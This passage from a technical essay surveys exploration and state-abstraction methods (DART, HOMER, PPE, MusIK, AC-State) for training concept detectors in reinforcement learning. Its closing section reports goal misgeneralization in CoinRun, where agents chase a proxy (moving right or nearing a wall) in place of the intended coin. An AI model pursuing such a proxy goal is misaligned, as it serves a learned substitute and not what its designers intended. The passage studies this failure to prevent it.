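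In a physical test, four people taught a robot to push objects aside and clear a path to a mustard bottle. The robot succeeded in 49% of attempts after ordinary demonstrations and 79% after demonstrations with DART's noise. Doubling the noise target lowered success to 72%, perhaps because the human supervisors could not cope with the disturbances. In four simulated walking tasks, DART did as well as DAgger. For a simulated humanoid, noise reduced the supervisor's reward during data collection by only 5%, while DAgger's policies earned over 80% less than the supervisor. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) extended the approach to more flexible policies.

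Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain when such noise is necessary. They build on an earlier proof that in some unstable continuous systems, a policy trained only on the expert's ordinary runs makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the run. No learning algorithm can prevent this, so the data have to change. Their method needs only one round of data collection:

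$$\text{executed action} = \pi^*(x_t) + \sigma z_t, \qquad \text{recorded label} = \pi^*(x_t).$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert and $x_t$ is the state that the noisy run has actually reached. Half of the runs in the main theorem contain noise and the other half are clean. If the expert can recover from small disturbances, and the policies and the environment are sufficiently smooth, then the total squared deviation from the expert's path is at most proportional to

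$$\frac{T}{\sigma^2} \times \text{(squared error on the mixed training data)}.$$

The error now grows in proportion to $T$ instead of exponentially. More noise also tightens the bound, up to a limit set by how smooth the system is.

The clean runs matter because noise in a nonlinear system shifts the typical path instead of averaging out. A learner with only noisy runs may therefore have too little data on the route the expert would normally take. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can leave an error proportional to $\sigma^4$, even when the learner fits its training data perfectly. A detector could have a similar problem if it were trained only on noisy runs and the agent then acted without noise.

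Zhang and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and it performed about as well as DAgger and DART. Recording the noisy actions as labels instead led to very poor performance. Laskey and colleagues had found that simple noise, equally strong in all directions, led to unsafe policies. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Laskey and colleagues used few clean runs and different noise levels. Their noise had a standard deviation of 1 for every control, compared with about 0.4 on HalfCheetah at the strongest setting Zhang and colleagues describe.

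*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a test with a scripted expert. Noise raised the success rate at some settings, but there was no clear evidence of the expected pattern, in which robots do better when they reconsider their actions more often. The expert's actions depended on earlier steps as well as the current state, so the noise may have obscured what the expert was trying to do. Noise can also be added while the expert is learning. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), some experts trained with more motor noise than the test environment contained were easier for another policy to imitate. The gain was substantial for a simulated humanoid and modest for a simulated dog.

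Some of these difficulties are specific to imitating actions. *Learning from the Best* (2026) shows that the squared error of a cloned policy is the sum of its own error and the variance of the demonstrated actions in each state. Training cannot remove that variance, so recording random actions makes the labels worse. A concept label describes the state, so a lava label is correct even if the agent stepped on the lava by accident. Detectors can therefore use noisy runs without this problem, provided that each label belongs to the state the agent actually reached.

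Noise around an expert's path mostly adds states close to that path. A policy needs these states if its main problem is small mistakes that build up. They would help a detector recognise an apple from a slightly unusual angle, but not a lava tile at the end of a side passage.

### Persistent excitation

Control engineers had studied a version of this problem for decades before deep learning. An adaptive controller, such as an aircraft autopilot, estimates unknown properties of a system while controlling it. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe the condition under which the estimates become correct. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the vector of signals that the controller multiplies by its estimated parameters, much as a linear detector multiplies features by weights. The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length $T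 > 0$ and a constant $\alpha > 0$ such that

$$\int_t^{t+T} \phi(\tau)\,\phi(\tau)^\top d\tau \;\ge\; \alpha I \qquad \text{for all } t \ge t_0.$$

At any moment, $\phi$ points in only one direction. The condition requires that, over every window of length $T$, the signals vary by at least a certain amount in every direction.

The small linear detector from earlier shows what goes wrong otherwise. Its features are red and round, so the apple is $(1,1)$ and bare floor is $(0,0)$. After $m$ visits to the apple, the sum that corresponds to the integral is

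$$m\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

which is zero in the direction $(1,-1)$, so the data can't show which feature matters. A visit to the lava, $(1,0)$, provides the missing direction. However, persistent excitation requires such a visit in every window. With $k = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a window would have to contain about 300,000 runs to have a 99% chance of including one.

Persistent excitation is necessary and sufficient for learning the true parameters in the systems that Annaswamy and Fradkov consider. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) describes it in machine-learning terms as a condition that leads to a perfect test error. Good control doesn't require persistent excitation, because a controller can follow its target with wrong parameters, as Annaswamy and Fradkov emphasise. Similarly, the corridor agent can collect its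 reward with a detector for red things. But without excitation, some adaptive systems later show "bursting", in which the parameter estimates drift unnoticed until the system suddenly behaves badly for a while.

Engineers can produce excitation by adding white noise to the controls, which Laskey and colleagues cite as a precedent for DART. Zhang and colleagues show that imitation needs less than full excitation. A policy's mistakes and the added noise both affect the state only through actions, so the noise mostly covers the directions in which mistakes would grow. But a concept detector may be wrong about states that small action errors would never produce, so the older, stricter condition of full excitation is the better guide.

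### Three equally good experts

Randomness doesn't always lower an agent's reward, because some tasks have many optimal routes. Morin and colleagues used such a task to test how an expert's randomness affects learning. On an empty 20 × 20 grid, an expert goes from the top left corner to the bottom right in 38 moves. At each step it moves right with a fixed probability and otherwise moves down, until it reaches an edge and has only one useful direction left. The researchers compared three experts with different probabilities of moving right. All three were optimal, and each supplied 26 runs, or 988 moves.

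If the probability of moving right were 1, the expert would visit 39 of the 400 cells. With a probability of one half, the expert could visit any cell, but it would enter the bottom left corner on average only once in $2^{19}$ runs, or about 524,000. Choosing randomly among good actions therefore covers a broad band of states around the diagonal but leaves the corners far from it practically unvisited.

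When few moves had labels, policies that copied a more random expert earned less reward. The labels were probably the cause, so this result doesn't necessarily count against random data. The same state could be labeled "right" in one run and "down" in another, so the learner needed more examples to estimate the probabilities. Morin and colleagues also trained a model to infer which action the expert had taken from the states before and after it. In this grid, each such pair of states has only one correct answer. Policies trained with this model's labels were much less affected by the expert's randomness.

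A concept detector resembles the second model, since the state determines the right answer, so the experiment suggests that random behaviour needn't make concepts harder to learn from a small number of labels. This evidence is indirect, because Morin and colleagues measured only reward, and the rule linking movement to action in an empty grid is very simple. A complicated concept might need many labels in each region of the state space, and random behaviour would spread the same number of labels more thinly.

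### What the randomness costs

In the corridor, $\varepsilon$-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ makes the average run only about one step longer. Random actions do more harm in some other tasks. In Morin and colleagues' grid, for example, an agent succeeds only if it arrives in exactly 38 moves. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, even a perfect policy would make a wrong move in at least 86% of runs.

Random actions can do much worse than lose reward. If lava lined one side of the corridor, a single random step could reach it, and about 20% of runs would end there. Making exploration safer often removes the examples that a detector trained on real visits needs, because the dangerous events are also the informative ones. Feldbaum described this conflict in control theory in 1960. As Annaswamy and Fradkov recount, a good controller has to combine probing, which improves its estimates, with caution, which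 keeps the system stable.

A rare state may have little influence on training even after the agent has visited it. Suppose the linear detector trains on $\varepsilon$-greedy data with $k = 3$, so the lava has 1/64,000 of the apple's weight in the loss. Gradient descent first raises both weights to about ½, which fits the apple. It then has to shift weight from red to round, using only the error on the lava examples. This second stage is about 256,000 times slower than the first. If training stops early, the detector will still give the lava a score of almost ½, even though the training data included lava examples with the right answer.

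A designer can reduce this problem by giving rare states more weight or keeping more of them in the training set. Pannacci and colleagues did something similar when they stored mainly runs with a non-zero reward. But if the agent has visited a state only a handful of times, a neural network can memorise those images and fail on other views of the same object, because extra weight doesn't add new views.

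Most agents become less random as they learn. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends reducing noise over time, because this generally improved performance and made it more consistent. It also notes that the data then become "more on-policy". Under $\varepsilon$-greedy with $k = 3$, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes visits to the lava a thousand times rarer. Softmax policies trained on reward alone can lose their randomness even when no schedule reduces it. If the detector trains only on recent runs, the examples from the early, more random policy eventually drop out of its data. Keeping all earlier examples, as DAgger does, prevents that loss, although examples from new runs will increasingly outnumber them.

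Policies can become less varied even when they learn only from demonstrations. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, followed robot policies that generate their actions at random from a learned distribution. For each starting situation $c$, let $q(c)$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds. They measured

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_c\left[1 - (1 - q(c))^k\right],$$

the average chance that at least one of $k$ attempts from the same start succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. With a large $k$, the measure shows in how many situations the policy can succeed at all. Sun and colleagues call this "coverage", although it counts situations the policy can solve, not states it visits.

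If a policy has a 50% chance of success from one starting situation and a 10% chance from another, its average pass@1 is 30% and its average pass@32 is about 98%. If further training changes those chances to 70% and 0%, pass@1 rises to 35% but pass@32 falls to 50%. Sun and colleagues found this pattern both in policies trained on single tasks and in one trained on 65 tasks. Pass@k with a large $k$ peaked earlier in training and then declined, while the average success rate continued to improve or levelled off.

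Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. When they trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations, the policies' actions in new situations became more alike at first, then diverged again. Each policy was presumably fitting peculiarities of its own set. On a threading task, an earlier version of a policy also produced better data for further training than the final version. They collected the same number of runs from each version, added the successful ones to the original demonstrations and trained new policies. These succeeded in 37% of attempts with the earlier version's runs and 32% with the final version's.

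Another of their experiments is closer to training a detector. They trained networks to predict how likely an action was to lead to success, again using runs from either the earlier or the final version of the policy. In new states, the networks trained on the earlier version's runs ranked pairs of actions correctly 53.4% of the time on the threading task and 58.9% on a task of putting away a mug, compared with 52.1% and 54.7% for those trained on the final version's runs. Guessing would give 50%, so none of the networks was good, and the differences are small. But as expected, the networks were slightly more accurate in new states when they were trained on runs from the more varied policy, even though the two versions had similar success rates.

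## Exploring on purpose while learning a state abstraction

An agent that explores by taking random actions reaches remote states only by luck. It could reach them reliably if it learned a separate policy for each one, for example a policy that goes straight to the lava. To learn these policies, it has to know which states exist and recognise them on arrival, so it needs a decoder, a state abstraction that recovers the hidden true state from each observation. But training the decoder requires data from those same remote states. Several algorithms learn the policies and the decoder together, under assumptions that make it possible to prove they work.

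### Block MDPs and policy covers

Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) named the usual model the block Markov decision process, or block MDP, in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*. A block MDP has a small, finite set of hidden states and a finite set of actions. An action $a$ in hidden state $s$ leads to hidden state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$. The agent receives an observation $x$, drawn from a distribution $q(x \mid s)$, instead of $s$ itself. The "block" assumption is that no observation can come from two different hidden states, so a perfect decoder $f^*(x) = s$ exists, although the agent doesn't know it. There may be infinitely many observations, since a camera hardly ever produces the same image twice. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that once the agent has a good decoder, it only has to deal with a small table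 of states.

The corridor's grey floor cells all look alike, so it is not a block MDP. Painting a different number on each cell would make it one, with 13 hidden states, even if the lighting varied from image to image.

Let $P_\pi(s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$, and let $\eta(s)$ be the highest such probability for any policy. (The theory treats one place at two different steps of a run as two states.) A set of policies $\Psi$ is an $\alpha$-policy cover if, for every state $s$,

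$$\max_{\pi\in\Psi} P_\pi(s) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\eta(s).$$

A policy cover keeps the coverage ratio small. Suppose the agent picks one of the $N$ policies in a cover at random for each run. It then reaches $s$ with probability at least $\alpha\,\eta(s)/N$, and no policy can reach $s$ with probability above $\eta(s)$, so $C \le N/\alpha$. At any step, the numbered corridor has at most 13 cells to cover. A cover with one ideal policy per cell therefore has a ratio of at most 13, compared with about 64,000 for the $\varepsilon$-greedy agent with $k = 3$.

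### What a merged pair of states can hide

*Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) explains why such a cover is hard to find. The agent can't learn a good decoder without data from the whole environment, and it can't explore the environment efficiently without a good decoder.

Suppose an agent in the numbered corridor learns one policy for reaching each abstract state it knows, then tries a random action when it arrives. Its decoder merges the first passage cell with the corridor cell to the right of the opening. The agent rewards itself for reaching the merged state, and it can earn the full reward by moving right along the corridor. If it settles on that policy, it never tries a random action from inside the passage, so it doesn't discover the second passage cell or the lava behind it. The agent's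 records look complete because it has a policy for reaching every abstract state it knows.

Splitting one state into several is a less serious mistake than merging different states. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, count the two kinds of error separately because a wrong merge can make exploration fail, while a wrong split only makes the agent learn redundant policies. Having very many splits does become a problem, however.

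### HOMER, step by step

Misra and colleagues' algorithm, HOMER, builds a cover for each step of the run in turn. Suppose it already has a cover $\Psi_{h-1}$ for step $h-1$.

1. HOMER picks a policy from $\Psi_{h-1}$ at random and follows it to step $h-1$. It records the observation $x$, takes a completely random action $a$, and records the next observation $x'$. It repeats this many times.
2. It turns the recordings into a training set. A coin toss decides whether it keeps a triple $(x, a, x')$ and labels it "real", or swaps in the $x'$ of another run and labels the result "fake".
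3. It trains a classifier to tell real triples from fake ones. The classifier has a bottleneck, which reduces each observation to one of $N$ numbers before the classifier can use it.
4. The number that the bottleneck gives to $x'$ becomes the abstract state of $x'$.
5. For each abstract state, the agent gives itself a reward of 1 for being there at step $h$ and 0 otherwise, and learns a policy for this reward. These policies form the cover $\Psi_h$.
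6. HOMER continues with step $h+1$.

After the last step, the agent can use the covers to learn a good policy for any reward function.

The classifier works because of what it has to compute. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the hidden states behind $x$ and $x'$, and let $\rho(s')$ be the share of recorded next observations that come from $s'$. The best possible estimate that a triple is real is

$$f(x,a,x') = \frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{p(s' \mid s,a) + \rho(s')}.$$

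The probability $q(x' \mid s')$ cancels out because an unusual image of $s'$ is equally unusual among the real and the fake triples. Storing the lighting or the camera noise therefore doesn't improve the classifier's estimate. If the four actions from each of two equally common cells lead to eight different cells, then $\rho(s') = 1/8$ for each destination. The correct estimate is $8/9$ for a triple with the right destination and 0 for one with a wrong destination.

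In the numbered corridor, moving right from the opening leads to one cell and moving up leads to another. A classifier that merged the two cells would mistake some fake triples for real ones, so training pushes it to separate them. It can merge two observations without losing accuracy only if $p(s' \mid s,a)/\rho(s')$ is the same for both, whatever the previous observation and action were. Misra and colleagues call such observations "backward kinematically inseparable", and prove that switching from one policy to another changes the probability of reaching each by the same factor. The best policy for reaching one is therefore also the best for reaching the other, so an agent that merges them can still learn to reach both.

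Misra and colleagues prove that, with high probability, HOMER finds a ½-policy cover for every step. The number of runs it needs grows only polynomially with the number of abstract states, actions and steps, and doesn't depend on the number of possible observations. The guarantee has several conditions:

- The environment must be a block MDP.
- The designer must supply an upper limit $N$ on the number of abstract states and a lower limit on $\eta_{\min}$, the value of $\eta(s)$ for the state that is hardest to reach.
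- The networks must be able to represent the correct classifier and the policies that HOMER needs.
- Training must find the best networks, which nobody can promise for deep networks.

The bound is also far too large to use for planning an experiment. One of its terms is $N^8|\mathcal{A}|^4H/\eta_{\min}^3$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps. With ten abstract states, $N^8$ alone is 100 million.

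### The combination lock

To test HOMER, Misra and colleagues built an environment in which undirected exploration has almost no chance of success. Their combination lock has 100 steps and ten actions. At each step the agent is in one of two good states, $a$ or $b$, or in a bad state $c$. Each good state has one correct action, which leads to $a$ or $b$ at the next step with equal probability. Any other action leads to $c$, which the agent can never leave. An agent that chooses correctly at all 100 steps earns a reward of 1. Falling into $c$ gives a reward of 0.1 half of the time, which encourages the agent to abandon the sequence early. The agent observes its state only through a vector that mixes the state and the step number with random noise.

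Random actions open the lock with probability $10^{-100}$. Memorising a sequence of actions doesn't help much either, because the correct actions for $a$ and $b$ differ at about 90 of the 100 steps, and the agent can't predict which state it will be in.

HOMER avoids the exponential growth because it relies on only one random action at a time. Suppose its cover for step $h-1$ consists of one policy that always reaches a good state and one that reaches $c$. Half of its recordings then start from a good state, and one random action in ten is correct, so one recording in 20 reaches a good state at step $h$, whether $h$ is 2 or 100.

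Misra and colleagues gave each algorithm up to 10 million runs to reach half of the maximum reward, on locks of various lengths:

| Algorithm | Longest lock solved |
|---|---|
| A2C and PPO, two standard algorithms with an entropy bonus | 3 steps |
| A2C and PPO with a bonus for unfamiliar observations | 25 steps |
| The algorithm of Du and colleagues | none |
| HOMER | 100 steps |

HOMER's abstraction had only one mistake across the 100 steps, where it merged two states that it should have kept apart. It also merged $a$ and $b$ at step 8, but correctly, because both happened to have the same correct action there.

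The algorithm of Du and colleagues represents each state by the probabilities of the states and actions that could have led to it, and its guarantee requires these probabilities to differ between any two states by some minimum margin. It failed on the lock because $a$ and $b$ at any step have exactly the same possible origins, so the algorithm merges them. Its policies depend only on the abstract state, so they have to take the same action in both. The part of HOMER's abstraction that guides exploration may also merge $a$ and $b$, but HOMER's policies depend on the observation, so they can still take different actions in the two states.

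The lock was designed to be hard for the other methods and suits HOMER well. A linear function of the observation is enough to identify the state, which wouldn't be true of camera images.

### Bonuses for unfamiliar observations

The bonus in the comparison is random network distillation (RND), which trains one network to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights on the observations the agent has collected. The prediction error tends to be large for unfamiliar observations, and the agent receives it as an extra reward. RND is much simpler than HOMER and makes no assumptions about hidden states, but on the 100-step lock, the agents with a bonus visited later steps less and less often.

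Researchers are still improving such bonuses. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several in DeepSea, a grid task with 1,275 states. After 10,000 runs, the paper's own method had visited every state, while PPO with RND had not but was still finding new ones. The method in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) rewards an agent for reaching future states that a learned representation of time fails to predict, on the grounds that an agent should only visit states where it has something to learn.

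Counting the states an agent has visited at least once is a weaker test than checking for a policy cover, because the agent may have been on the lava once without having learned how to return. Coverage figures also depend on how easy the environment is. In the small maze in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026), a random policy reaches about 76% of the cells.

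### Training objectives that merge the wrong states

HOMER's real-or-fake task is one of many ways to train a state abstraction, and several better-known methods can merge states that must be kept separate for exploration.

Autoencoding trains a network to compress an observation and then reconstruct it. Misra and colleagues give an example where each observation is a string of bits. The first bit is the hidden state, the others are coin tosses, and the network can store only one bit. Suppose the state bit is 0 in 90% of observations. If the network doesn't store the state bit, it can always guess 0 and be wrong 10% of the time. If it doesn't store a coin toss, its guess for that bit will be wrong 50% of the time. Storing a coin toss therefore reduces the reconstruction error more, so the best autoencoder discards the state.

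**Inverse dynamics** trains a network to predict which action the agent took between two consecutive observations. This removes anything the agent can't influence, but it can also remove things the agent can influence, such as its position. For example, the numbered cells of a long corridor can be grouped into three abstract states, labelled 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on. A step to the right always changes the label from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 or 2 to 0, and a step to the left does the reverse. Away from the ends, these three states are therefore enough to predict every action, however long the corridor is.

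This happens with real robots too. In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) moved a robot arm between nine positions and trained several kinds of abstraction on photographs of it. The abstraction trained with inverse dynamics merged the centre-left, centre and centre-right positions, as their theory had predicted. An autoencoder merged positions that looked similar.

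**Bisimulation** merges states that match in their rewards and transitions. Until the agent finds a reward, all states look equally unrewarding, so the network can merge them all into a single abstract state, which doesn't help the agent find that first reward.

These are worst cases, and Misra and colleagues stress that the same objectives may work well in other algorithms and environments. But a designer can't use a low training loss to rule out these failures, because the merged abstraction achieves the lowest possible loss in each example.

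### Backgrounds that change by themselves

HOMER, too, fails when the background changes predictably over time for reasons unrelated to the agent. Efroni and colleagues describe an agent walking past a pond with ducks. If a fake triple combines two images taken at different times, the ducks may be in incompatible positions, which helps the classifier detect the fake. HOMER then needs a separate abstract state for every arrangement of ducks, and the number of states to explore becomes enormous.

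Their own algorithm, PPE, instead predicts which sequence of actions led to each observation. It keeps a list of action sequences, extends each by every possible action, and runs them in random order. It then trains a classifier to identify the sequence from the final observation alone. The ducks don't help the classifier, because the agent's actions don't affect them. If the classifier can't tell two sequences apart, they presumably lead to the same place, and PPE drops one of them. The remaining sequences form the policy cover. This works only if the same actions almost always lead to the same place, so PPE wouldn't be suitable for Misra and colleagues' lock, where even a correct action has a random outcome.

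On a similar lock with predictable outcomes and a changing background, PPE solved all lengths up to 40 steps within 500,000 runs. PPO with RND solved lengths up to 10 steps. HOMER, a version of HOMER with inverse dynamics, and a bisimulation method did not solve even the shortest lock, with five steps.

Efroni and colleagues also tested PPE on images of a 7 × 7 gridworld with lava and walls, with coloured ellipses drifting across them. After 200,000 runs per step, PPE made no wrong merges and only a few wrong splits in about 200,000 comparisons between sequences. HOMER's decoder did no better than random guessing, even at the second step.

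*Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) introduces STEEL, an algorithm that doesn't require the agent to return to the same starting point after each run. PPE does require this, which often means that somebody has to carry the robot back. STEEL has the agent repeat a sequence of actions. Because the outcomes are predictable, the agent must eventually enter a cycle, where it can observe the same states as often as it needs to. STEEL then computes a new sequence that is certain to take the agent out of the part of the environment already learned. In a lock with 40 states and two actions, where a mistake sends the agent back to the start, random actions have about a 1 in 550 billion chance per attempt of getting from one end to the other. STEEL recovered the whole lock in all 20 trials, in about 10 million steps on average.

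Because of its guarantee, STEEL needs far more steps than earlier methods in easier environments. It took 41 million steps to learn a maze with 68 positions, while earlier methods without such a guarantee needed between 1,000 and 10,000.

### States that are hard to reach

HOMER's bound contains $1/\eta_{\min}^3$, a factor of a billion if even the best policy reaches some state only once in 1,000 runs. *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) removes this factor with an algorithm called MusIK, which trains its decoder to predict the agent's own action from the current observation and a later one, possibly many steps ahead. In the long corridor with repeating labels, this can expose the mistake, because the agent's first action differs depending on whether it later ends up three cells further on or back where it started.

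For each state that some policy can reach with probability at least $\varepsilon$, MusIK finds a policy that reaches it at least a quarter as often as the best policy does. The number of runs it needs grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The designer no longer needs to know how hard the hardest state is to reach, but has to choose $\varepsilon$, which determines which states the agent may ignore. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the guarantee doesn't cover a state that the best policy reaches in 0.5% of runs, even though a detector for a rare but dangerous condition might need examples of that state.

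### Tests with camera images

Lamb and colleagues use a related objective in an algorithm called AC-State. It predicts the first action taken between one observation and another several steps later, with a bottleneck that favours as few abstract states as possible. In the test with the robot arm, the background contained a television, flashing lights and moving people. AC-State recovered the arm's nine positions perfectly from six hours of random movement, or 14,000 photographs.

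Random movement was enough there because every position was easy to reach. It was also enough in a maze shown alongside eight other mazes, each with its own moving agent, where 3,000 samples gave an almost perfect decoder. Lamb and colleagues then added actions that send the agent back to the start, which made up one third of all actions. The chance of avoiding them for 20 random steps is $(2/3)^{20}$, or about 1 in 3,300. With 25,000 samples, a random policy reached at most 25% of the maze. An agent that repeatedly planned a route to a rarely visited abstract state reached all of it.

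AC-State was also tested on photographs from inside real houses, with a camera that tilted up or down at random. It captured the agent's position and ignored the tilt better than the methods it was compared with. But the 20,000 images came from random movement, so this test supports using the objective on realistic images but not using it to explore.

Recent robotics research uses similar objectives without searching for a policy cover. *CF-JEPA* (2026) trains a world model, a network that predicts the effects of actions, and uses inverse dynamics to separate what the agent can control from what it can't. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) reconstructs a whole sequence of actions from the first and last states. *IRIS* (2026) learns a robot's inverse dynamics from random actions, which require no human supervision.

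### From abstract states to concepts

With a correct decoder, an annotator could label each abstract state once instead of labelling thousands of images. In the numbered corridor, 13 labels would be enough to define "apple" in every lighting condition.

This works only for concepts that the decoder preserves. If an apple is red or green at random each time the agent arrives, and the colour doesn't affect what happens next, HOMER may merge the two states, and then no label on the merged state can distinguish red apples from green ones. Lamb and colleagues list the detailed visual textures of objects among the things a decoder may discard. The decoder is more likely to preserve lava that ends the run, since it changes what the agent can do next.

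Labels also make the decoder easier to learn. *To Distill or Decide?* reports that learning in a block MDP without knowing the hidden states is provably harder than the corresponding supervised learning problem. If a simulator supplies the hidden states during training, supervised learning is enough to find a decoder, but the decoder is accurate only on average over the states the exploring policy visits. The agent therefore still needs a policy that reaches every state.

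A designer can therefore use the policy cover without the abstraction. The agent runs the policies in the cover, and an annotator labels a sample of the raw images to train a separate concept detector. In a block MDP, the policy affects which hidden states the agent visits but not how each one looks, so within each state, red and green apples appear in the same proportions under every policy. This means the limit $C \le N/\alpha$ also applies to the images. For 13 states and a ½-policy cover, a detector with an error of 0.1% on the cover's data has an error of at most 2.6% under any policy in the same environment.

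## Testing a detector on states the agent did not visit or could not reach

That limit holds only in the environment where the agent built its policy cover, and few designers have one. Most have a trained detector and recorded runs. The obvious way to test the detector is to hold back some of the recordings.

### Why held-out recordings hide the failure

If the designer shuffles all the recorded frames and sets 20% aside for testing, a detector that had merely memorised its training images would pass. Consecutive frames are almost identical, and the chance that at least one of a test frame's two neighbours is in the training set is $1 - 0.2^2$, or 96%.

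Splitting by frame also makes the test look bigger than it is. Lighting and layout may differ between runs but stay the same within each run, so 20 runs of 100 frames contain only 20 independent examples of lighting and layout, not 2,000. If a detector makes no mistakes in $n$ independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence). This limit is 0.15% for 2,000 trials but 15% for 20.

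Setting aside whole runs fixes both problems. The test then gives a fair estimate of the error on states this policy visits, but no information about the error on other states. In the corridor, a held-out greedy run is a copy of the training runs, so "red means apple" scores 100%. The designer needs test states that the agent's own policy doesn't visit.

### Random actions, borrowed states and edited games

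In 2018, Witty and colleagues tried several ways of getting states that an agent had not visited or could not reach. Their agent played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns points for covering the segments of a grid and dies on touching any of five enemies. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. They wrote their own version of the game so that they could edit its state directly.

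For off-policy states, they used three methods:

- The agent played normally for between 100 and 900 steps, then took 10 or 20 random actions before continuing.
- The agent took over partway through a game that another trained agent had been playing.
- The agent took over partway through a game recorded by one of four human players.

To create states the agent could not reach, the researchers edited the game before it began. They removed up to four enemies, moved one enemy along its path, added a line segment, filled in up to four segments, or started the player in a new position.

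Some small edits had large effects. In one example, filling in one segment put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell by a factor of about ten. Filled segments and new starting positions did the most damage. The agent mostly stood still and often died without covering a single segment.

A low score could also mean that the edited game is harder. To check this, Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each edited version. These agents earned 94% of the original agent's normal reward with an added segment, 90% with new starting positions, 77% with filled segments and 74% with a moved enemy, so good play was possible in all four. With enemies removed, they earned only 14%, so a low score in that test is weak evidence of poor generalisation.

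The network's estimates of future reward failed when its behaviour did. In normal play, the errors were small, and the estimates were too high about as often as too low, but in off-policy and unreachable states they were always too high.

More varied training improved generalisation. An agent that began each training run with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much reward as the original agent, both when started from the human players' states and in all the edited games. Longer training on the usual data slightly reduced generalisation.

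These experiments measured values and returns, not concept labels, so they are only indirect evidence about detectors. An agent can recognise everything on the screen and still act badly. The correct value of a state also depends on what the agent does next, unlike a concept label such as whether an enemy is present.

A follow-up in a simpler environment suggests that poor perception wasn't the only cause. Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, trained agents to reach a goal on a small empty grid, then tested them with the goal in a cell where it had never been during training. The DQN almost always failed because it got stuck in a loop, for example moving up one cell and then back down. A policy that chose its actions at random from learned probabilities could escape such loops. Charniak then centred that policy's input image on the agent, and finally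 built the grid's rotational and mirror symmetry into the network. The table gives the share of test games completed.

| Method | 1 training game | 16 training games |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 7% | 5% |
| Random choice from learned probabilities | 18% | 28% |
| The same, with the agent at the centre | 35% | 90% |
| The same, with built-in symmetry | 89% | 100% |

The last two rows show how the right restriction on a network lets it extrapolate from very little data. But the restriction has to suit the concept. For example, a network that treats mirror images alike cannot learn to detect "door on the left".

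### Features that the environment never separates

Exploration can't separate features that always occur together in the training environment. Suppose the apple in the corridor has a stem, and nothing else there is round or has a stem. An agent that visits all 13 cells learns from the lava that redness isn't enough, but it has no evidence on whether roundness or the stem makes something an apple. The linear detector from earlier, with a third feature for the stem, would give roundness and the stem a weight of ½ each. It would then score a ball at ½, no matter how long the agent had explored.

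Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created this situation in CoinRun, the video game from the earlier example of an agent running past a coin that had been moved. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching the coin. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 varied, generated levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin in random places. The agents' failure is an example of "goal misgeneralisation", where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

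The success rate alone can hide the failure, because an agent running to the right often touches the coin by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the standard agent's apparent success was almost entirely luck.

The critic is the part of this experiment closest to a concept detector. It is a network that estimates future reward from the image and helps to train the policy. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates on 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In training, the wall at the end of a level had predicted the reward just as well as the coin did.

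The policy and the critic learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they were trained on the same runs. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran on through it in all 114 cases. The critic had learned "near the wall" and the policy had learned "further right", so a designer can't assume that a policy's behaviour reveals what its detector has learned.

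We also can't safely guess which feature a network will rely on. In another test, agents that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young found the opposite in their mazes.

### Breaking the tie in a few levels

The fix is to change the environment so that the features sometimes occur separately. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could find it anywhere in the level.

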